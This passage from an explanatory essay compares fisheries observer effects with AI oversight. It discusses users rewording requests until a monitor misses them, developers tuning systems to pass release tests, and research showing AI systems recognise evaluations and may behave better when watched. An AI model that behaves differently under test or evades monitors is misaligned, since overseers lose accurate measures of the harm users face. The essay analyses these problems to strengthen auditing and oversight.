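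The case also shows that two of the seven questions can be hard to settle even for a hosted service. On authority, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It said the order gave no details of the concern and that officials had described only a narrow way around the safeguards. This is Anthropic's account, and a published limit would have made the dispute easier for outsiders to judge.

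Anthropic said that other public systems could find the same software flaws. If so, disabling one system did little to reduce the danger, just as closing a fishing ground to one country's boats does little for a stock that other countries still fish. Johnson and Pine exclude many problems from adaptive management because, as here, several decision makers are pursuing their own agendas.

### Skippers, users and developers

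A cod may swim away from a survey net whether or not anyone is counting, but skippers react to the counting itself and to the rules that follow from it. Fulton, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Human behaviour*, call people's behaviour the key source of uncertainty in fisheries management.

*Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* describes two ways observer data can misrepresent a fleet. Crews may fish differently when an observer is aboard, and the observer programme may cover some parts of the fleet more than others. In both cases the observed trips do not represent the rest, which can distort estimates of discards (fish thrown back) and the stock assessments that use them.

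Observers also affect what skippers report. *Fishery observers address arctic fishery discards* compared hauls with and without an observer, matched by species, gear, vessel, owner, year, licence and location. Skippers systematically reported fewer discards when no observer was aboard. The gap was widest in the less valuable fisheries, contrary to what earlier theory had suggested.

What happens on unobserved trips is hard to estimate. The *SSC Sub Panel Peer Review Report*, a 2019 review for the council that manages New England's fisheries, discusses a method that predicts the catch on unobserved trips from the catch on observed ones. The predictions differed from the reported catch, which suggests that some boats may have left fish out of their reports. This inference holds only if observed trips are typical. If crews fish differently with an observer aboard, the method cannot distinguish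 unreported catch from the change in how they fish.

The people who build and use AI are therefore more like fishing fleets than fish. A user who wants a forbidden answer rewords the request until the monitor misses it. A developer that knows which test decides a release can tune the system to pass that test. Some British boat owners have built powerful boats just under 10 metres long because lighter rules apply below that length, and an AI developer could similarly keep its training just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

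Since 2016, some New England groundfish boats have carried cameras in place of some of the observers. If a camera records every trip and reviewers choose afterwards which footage to check, the crew cannot behave well only on the trips that will be reviewed. Developers can likewise record all sessions and later choose at random which ones to audit.

### When the AI system recognises the test

An AI system may also behave differently when it is observed, which fish stocks do not do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI systems a mix of records from safety and ability tests and records of real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one record of each kind, each system would correctly pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest system did best.

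Li and colleagues measured whether systems can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They cite some evidence that recognition affects behaviour, from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and the systems' behaviour on safety tests changed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and does not always mention this in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one leading system was misaligned, because the system mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open systems, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead for this reason.

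It is uncertain how often recognising a test changes an AI system's behaviour, but in the worst case, a system never misbehaves when it recognises one. Suppose such a system causes harm in 1% of real sessions. If it recognises 60% of test sessions, testers will measure a harm rate of 0.4%. If its successor recognises 80%, they will measure 0.2%. The harm rate will appear to have halved, although users still face a rate of 1%. Better fishing gear can hide a shrinking stock in the same way.

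It is also dangerous for a system to mistake real use for a test, as in the break-ins during Irregular's tests. A test may therefore make a system look better or worse than it is in real use.

Replaying old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, makes a test look more like real use but may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried a similar method, and the style of the system that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the record looked like a test. Random audits of real sessions avoid this problem if nothing in a session shows that someone will review it. But they begin only after release, so users are the first to encounter any hidden fault.

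### Harvesting fish and preventing harm

Fisheries managers and AI overseers also have different goals for the quantities they estimate. People want fish, so catching none is a waste, and the best catch in Schaefer's equation is somewhere between none and all. Overseers don't want any AI harm, but they accept some risk of it because the system is useful and more checking costs money or makes the system less useful. The rule of keeping the stock at half its unfished size therefore has no equivalent in AI oversight.

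As a fish stock recovers, surveys catch more fish and the estimate of its size usually becomes more precise. But as an AI system becomes safer, reviewers find fewer harms, so their estimate of the harm rate becomes less precise relative to the rate itself. If they expect to find ten harms in a month's audit, chance alone will typically move the count by about a third. If they expect one, chance will typically move it by about 100%.

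Restricting an AI system can work faster than cutting a fishing quota, because new harm from a hosted system stops the day the company switches it off, while a depleted stock needs years to recover. However, a stock can eventually replace the fish it lost, but a person whose medical records were leaked by an AI agent cannot make them private again.

Bycatch, the accidental catch of unwanted animals, is the part of fisheries closest to AI oversight. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a year and observers join 2,000 of them. If one trip in 500 kills a protected turtle, the fleet kills about 20 a year and the observers see about four. If one trip in 5,000 does, the fleet kills about two a year and the observers see none in 67% of years. A year in which observers see no deaths rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 15 deaths a year across the fleet, which is far too weak an assurance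 for a population of 100 turtles.

Managers who cannot count an event reliably can still check the safeguards against it. US rules require many shrimp trawlers to fit a turtle excluder device, a grid that guides turtles out of the net. An inspector can check the grid in port even if no turtle has ever swum into it. Similarly, an AI developer can confirm before every test that the network is sealed, or have a bank attempt a payment above an agent's limit to check that it is blocked.

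There may be nothing to count for the most extreme harms. In its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though it had not observed a catastrophe. A fisheries manager would also widen the safety margin when less certain.

The fisheries lessons about measurement still apply to AI despite the difference in aims, because they concern the errors people make in estimating a hidden quantity, whether or not anyone values it. Random samples are still better than convenient ones, and a group that keeps the old version still helps separate the effects of a change from those of outside events. Deciding in advance what will trigger a restriction matters at least as much for AI as for fisheries, because a company earns money from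 the system while other people may bear the harm.

Learning from mistakes works less well in AI oversight than in fisheries. A salmon manager who misjudges an experiment loses part of a harvest, and the next generation of fish can make up the loss. Where AI could cause severe and irreversible harm, overseers have to set limits before the first serious case and learn from near misses, failed safeguards and tests in sealed networks.
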